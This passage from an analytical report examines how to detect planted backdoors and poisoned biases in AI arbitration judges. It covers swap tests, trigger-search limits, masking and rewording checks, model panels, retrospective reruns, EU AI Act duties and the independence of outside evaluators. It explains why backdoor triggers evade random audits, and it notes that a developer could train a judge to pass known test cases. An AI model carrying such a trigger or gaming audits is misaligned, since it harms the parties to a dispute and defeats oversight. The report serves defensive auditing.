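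Anyone who can send cases to the judge can run this test. At 20 cents a ruling, 720 pairs cost about $290 and 7,800 cost about $3,100. Finding 7,800 different cases is harder, and they do need to be different, because running one case thousands of times shows only how the judge treats that case. The best source is the operator's own archive, which most auditors won't have access to.

An auditor who tests many firms also has to allow for false alarms, because 100 fair comparisons at the 5% level will produce about five. Keeping the chance of even one false alarm near 5% raises the number of pairs needed to detect a 4.6-point bias from 370 to about 880 per firm. For the 100 firms that use an arbitration service most, that is 88,000 pairs, which would cost about $35,000.

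Swapping the firms' names can't detect a bias towards suppliers in general, because whichever firm is named as the supplier benefits both before and after the swap. The auditor needs an outside standard, such as experienced arbitrators deciding the same cases. If the arbitrators disagreed with the judge in 30% of cases, detecting a 2.3-point bias towards suppliers would take about 4,450 cases. At $500 per human decision, that would cost about $2.2 million, so a trade association that planted such a bias could be fairly confident that nobody would pay to find it.

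A failed swap test also doesn't show that anyone planted the bias, since models treat some names differently even when no one intended it. Tellwick has the same grounds to object whether or not someone planted it.

### Why random tests miss triggers

Suppose an auditor runs n test cases and sees no bad rulings. If the judge's true failure rate were p, the chance of that result would be (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives

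p ≈ 3/n

If the judge passes all 3,000 tests, the auditor can be 95% confident that it fails in less than 0.1% of cases. But this applies only if real cases are drawn in the same way as the tests. That is a reasonable assumption for accidental faults, which don't depend on what the auditor chose to test, but an attacker with a backdoor picks a trigger because it is unlikely to appear in a test.

If the auditor picked supplier names at random from a list of 20,000 firms, 3,000 tests would have a 14% chance of including Orsby at least once. Even if one did, a single ruling for Orsby in a close case would look normal. A trigger made of two ordinary words from a 50,000-word vocabulary could be any of 2.5 billion combinations, more than any audit could test.

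Guessing who might have planted a backdoor is much more efficient than random testing. In arbitration, the firms with a reason to plant one are those that expect many disputes, and the operator knows their names. If a backdoor added 25 points to Orsby's chance of winning in either role, a swap test using Orsby's name would need only about 35 pairs to detect it, even after correcting for testing 100 firms. Testing all 100 would cost about $1,400.

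That would catch the simplest backdoor, but not one triggered by a phrase in Orsby's standard terms or by a date after the audit. Scanners for open-weight models can search more widely, though they work best on fixed responses. An auditor can therefore report that the judge passed tests for the named triggers, but can't rule out others.

### Checking the dispute itself

Any trigger that affects Tellwick's case must be somewhere in what the judge reads for that case. The operator, unlike the auditor, can therefore test that one file without searching every possible input.

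The operator runs the file as the parties submitted it, then a second version in which neutral labels replace the firms' names everywhere, including letterheads and email addresses. A third version keeps the names, but a model from another developer rewords both sides' submissions. If Orsby wins with its name in the file and loses without it, the name affected the result. If the result changes after rewording, some phrase may have affected it. In Graf and colleagues' experiment, rewriting usually removed a nonsense trigger.

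One rerun isn't enough in a close case, because even an uncompromised judge may change its ruling between runs. Suppose a backdoor raises Orsby's chance in this dispute from 50% to 75%. To detect that difference by the same standards as before, the operator would need about 58 runs of each version, which would cost $23 in total. Detecting a shift of 2.3 percentage points would take about 7,400 runs of each and cost nearly $3,000. Rerunning won't help if the judge always gives the more probable verdict, but the operator can compare the probabilities directly if the model's provider reveals them.

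These reruns can't remove a trigger that is part of the dispute. If the backdoor responds to a port closure, a faithful rewording will still mention the closure. Planted deference to experts would also remain, because a paraphrased engineer's letter still comes from an engineer. Masking fails if the contract describes a product that only Orsby makes. An untriggered bias towards suppliers is the same in every version, and the model that does the rewording could also be biased.

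Rewording can also damage an honest argument, which is why Tong and colleagues rejected it as a defence. The operator can avoid this problem by using the reworded version only as a check. The judge's ruling on the original file stands unless the reworded version gets a different ruling, in which case a person decides. This would send more close cases to people even when the judge has no planted bias, but a planted bias does the most damage in those cases.

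### Would a panel of models help?

An operator could also have three models from different developers judge each case and take the majority ruling. Suppose each model would choose Orsby in half of close cases, independently of the others, but an attacker has biased one of them to choose Orsby 75% of the time. The panel then rules for Orsby in 62.5% of close cases, so the attacker gains 12.5 percentage points instead of 25.

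The usual objection is that the models aren't independent, because they all learn from much the same web pages. Kota's test on prediction markets supports this, since the models tended to fail on the same questions and voting barely improved their accuracy.

If only one model is poisoned, however, agreement between the other two limits the damage, because the biased model decides the result only when they disagree. If they disagree in 20% of close cases instead of 50%, its bias adds 5 percentage points to Orsby's chance instead of 12.5.

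The panel makes bias worse when all three models share it. If each model independently chose Orsby 75% of the time, the majority would choose it 84% of the time, because voting cancels random disagreement and leaves the shared preference. A shared bias of 2.3 points would grow to about 3.4 points.

A panel is thus a good defence against a dishonest employee, contractor or distributor, who can usually reach only one developer's model, but a poor one against text planted on the open web. Nobody has published a test of how often the same planted text biases models from several developers. Each developer filters its data and post-trains its models separately, so the bias may not survive in all of them. The panel's models should at least be built on different base models, since three products fine-tuned from the same open-weight model could all contain a backdoor planted in it.

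A three-model panel roughly triples the cost of a ruling. The operator can get more from the panel by calling in a person when the models disagree, as Kota recommends.

### Reviewing rulings over time

Tellwick sees only one case, while the operator sees all of Orsby's. In 50 balanced cases, a fair judge would give Orsby about 25 wins, and chance alone would rarely give it more than 32. Under the optimistic backdoor estimate, Orsby would win 38. But a supplier that settles its weak cases could win 38 honestly, so the win rate alone is weak evidence of bias.

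Rerunning the old cases with the names masked distinguishes between the two explanations. Orsby should still win its strong cases, but it should lose about 13 that it won because of the backdoor. If masking also changed five other rulings at random, about 15 or 16 changes would go against Orsby and two or three in its favour. A fair judge would produce such a lopsided result less than 1% of the time. The fifty reruns would cost $10.

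Of the checks in the sequence, this one has the most power for the effort it takes, and the auditor doesn't have to guess which phrase or fact combines with Orsby's name. The auditor does need the old files and the old model. Suttle and Lillis had to replace one of their judges partway through because Google had withdrawn it, and an arbitration service that relies on a commercial model could have the same problem. The service should get a promise of continued access before it hears its first case.

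The review also comes too late for the firms that have already lost, and it can't detect much when a firm has had only three or four cases. Arbitration files are confidential, so an outsider needs the operator's permission to do the review. In a prediction market, the evidence and prompt may already be public, in which case anyone could rerun the judge on the contracts that paid a suspicious trader.

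### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes some AI judges as high-risk. These include systems that help a court research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case, and systems used similarly in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. A recital (part of the Act's explanatory introduction) limits the dispute resolution category to proceedings whose outcomes have legal effects for the parties. An award for $80,000 would qualify if the arbitration fell under EU law. A prediction market that settles its own contracts is harder to classify, because there may be no dispute between two parties.

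The Act also requires developers of high-risk systems to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data (data poisoning) and on pretrained components. They must examine their data for possible biases, keep logs and design the system so that people can oversee it. The recital that limits the arbitration category also says that AI may support judges but a human must make the final decision.

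These duties don't apply to this group of high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). An amending law postponed the earlier deadline, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. The others were still in development, so developers won't find official guidance on how many swap tests are enough.

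For most high-risk uses, including dispute resolution, the 2024 text lets developers assess their own systems without an outside body. So a company could build an AI judge, decide what testing it needs, and declare that it complies. Regulators can investigate later, but Tellwick would have no independent report before agreeing to the process.

### What outside evaluators can publish

Two leading developers have recently given outsiders more access than the Act would require. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include holding no equity in the company.

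Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, quotes the terms for publishing METR's reports. Anthropic can't veto a report but can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

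METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help competitors. The redactions in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), from an earlier exercise with four companies, removed almost nothing important to the conclusions.

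For an AI judge, such redactions would hide much of what the parties need. Anthropic gives training information, which includes provenance, as an example of what it can't share publicly. An auditor could report that the judge was clean without being able to show Tellwick why.

OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four assessors in November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

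Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of its six-week project. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can request redactions. Transluce will disclose which requests OpenAI refused. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the full report. If an arbitration service used a private version of a model, a similar rule could keep an entire audit from the parties to a dispute.

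Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project by six people, who are allowed to explain publicly the limits on their work. By December, OpenAI had narrowed the project, which might leave Apollo unable to reach a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). In NPR's earlier *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), researchers said the programme fell far short of what the company had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the projects but says they don't meet chief executive Sam Altman's pledge of employee-level access.

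These projects look for dangers such as deception and attempts to escape human control. The published plans don't cover slanted rulings in commercial disputes, so Tellwick would learn little from a good METR or Apollo report about whether an AI judge would rule fairly in the dispute over late steel.

### Who should appoint and pay the auditor

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't remove its examiners. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR fails as a check because Anthropic can revoke its access, and because some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. METR discloses those ties. Gyges says the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

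METR's blunt statement about the redacted evidence counts in METR's favour, since an evaluator anxious to keep its access might have said less. But the parties to a dispute shouldn't have to judge an auditor's character, so the terms of appointment should deter anyone from punishing the auditor for an unwelcome finding.

An operator that hires its own auditor can choose one that asks few questions. The developer has the same incentive to choose a lenient auditor, and it may also care about the rulings, for example when the model settles a market on the developer's own valuation. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which removes one source of pressure, but a charity is unlikely to fund audits of construction arbitration. Tellwick won't spend $35,000 on an audit to protect $80,000, while Orsby might gladly pay for one if it could choose the auditor.

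A fee on every case would spread the cost. If a full annual audit cost $300,000 and the service heard 3,000 cases a year, each side would pay $50 per case. A service with few cases would have to cover most of the cost itself at first.

Associations of buyers and suppliers could agree on a list of auditors and draw one at random for a fixed term. The operator would give the auditor access but could not dismiss the auditor or delay the report, and could redact only the parties' confidential information. If a developer insisted on further redactions, it could let a second auditor, chosen by the other side's association, see the same evidence.

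An auditor, unlike a model, can take a bribe, but choosing the auditor at random makes it harder for Orsby to know whom to approach. Publishing the test cases after each audit would let others repeat the work. Each new audit would then need new cases, because a developer could train its judge to pass the old ones.
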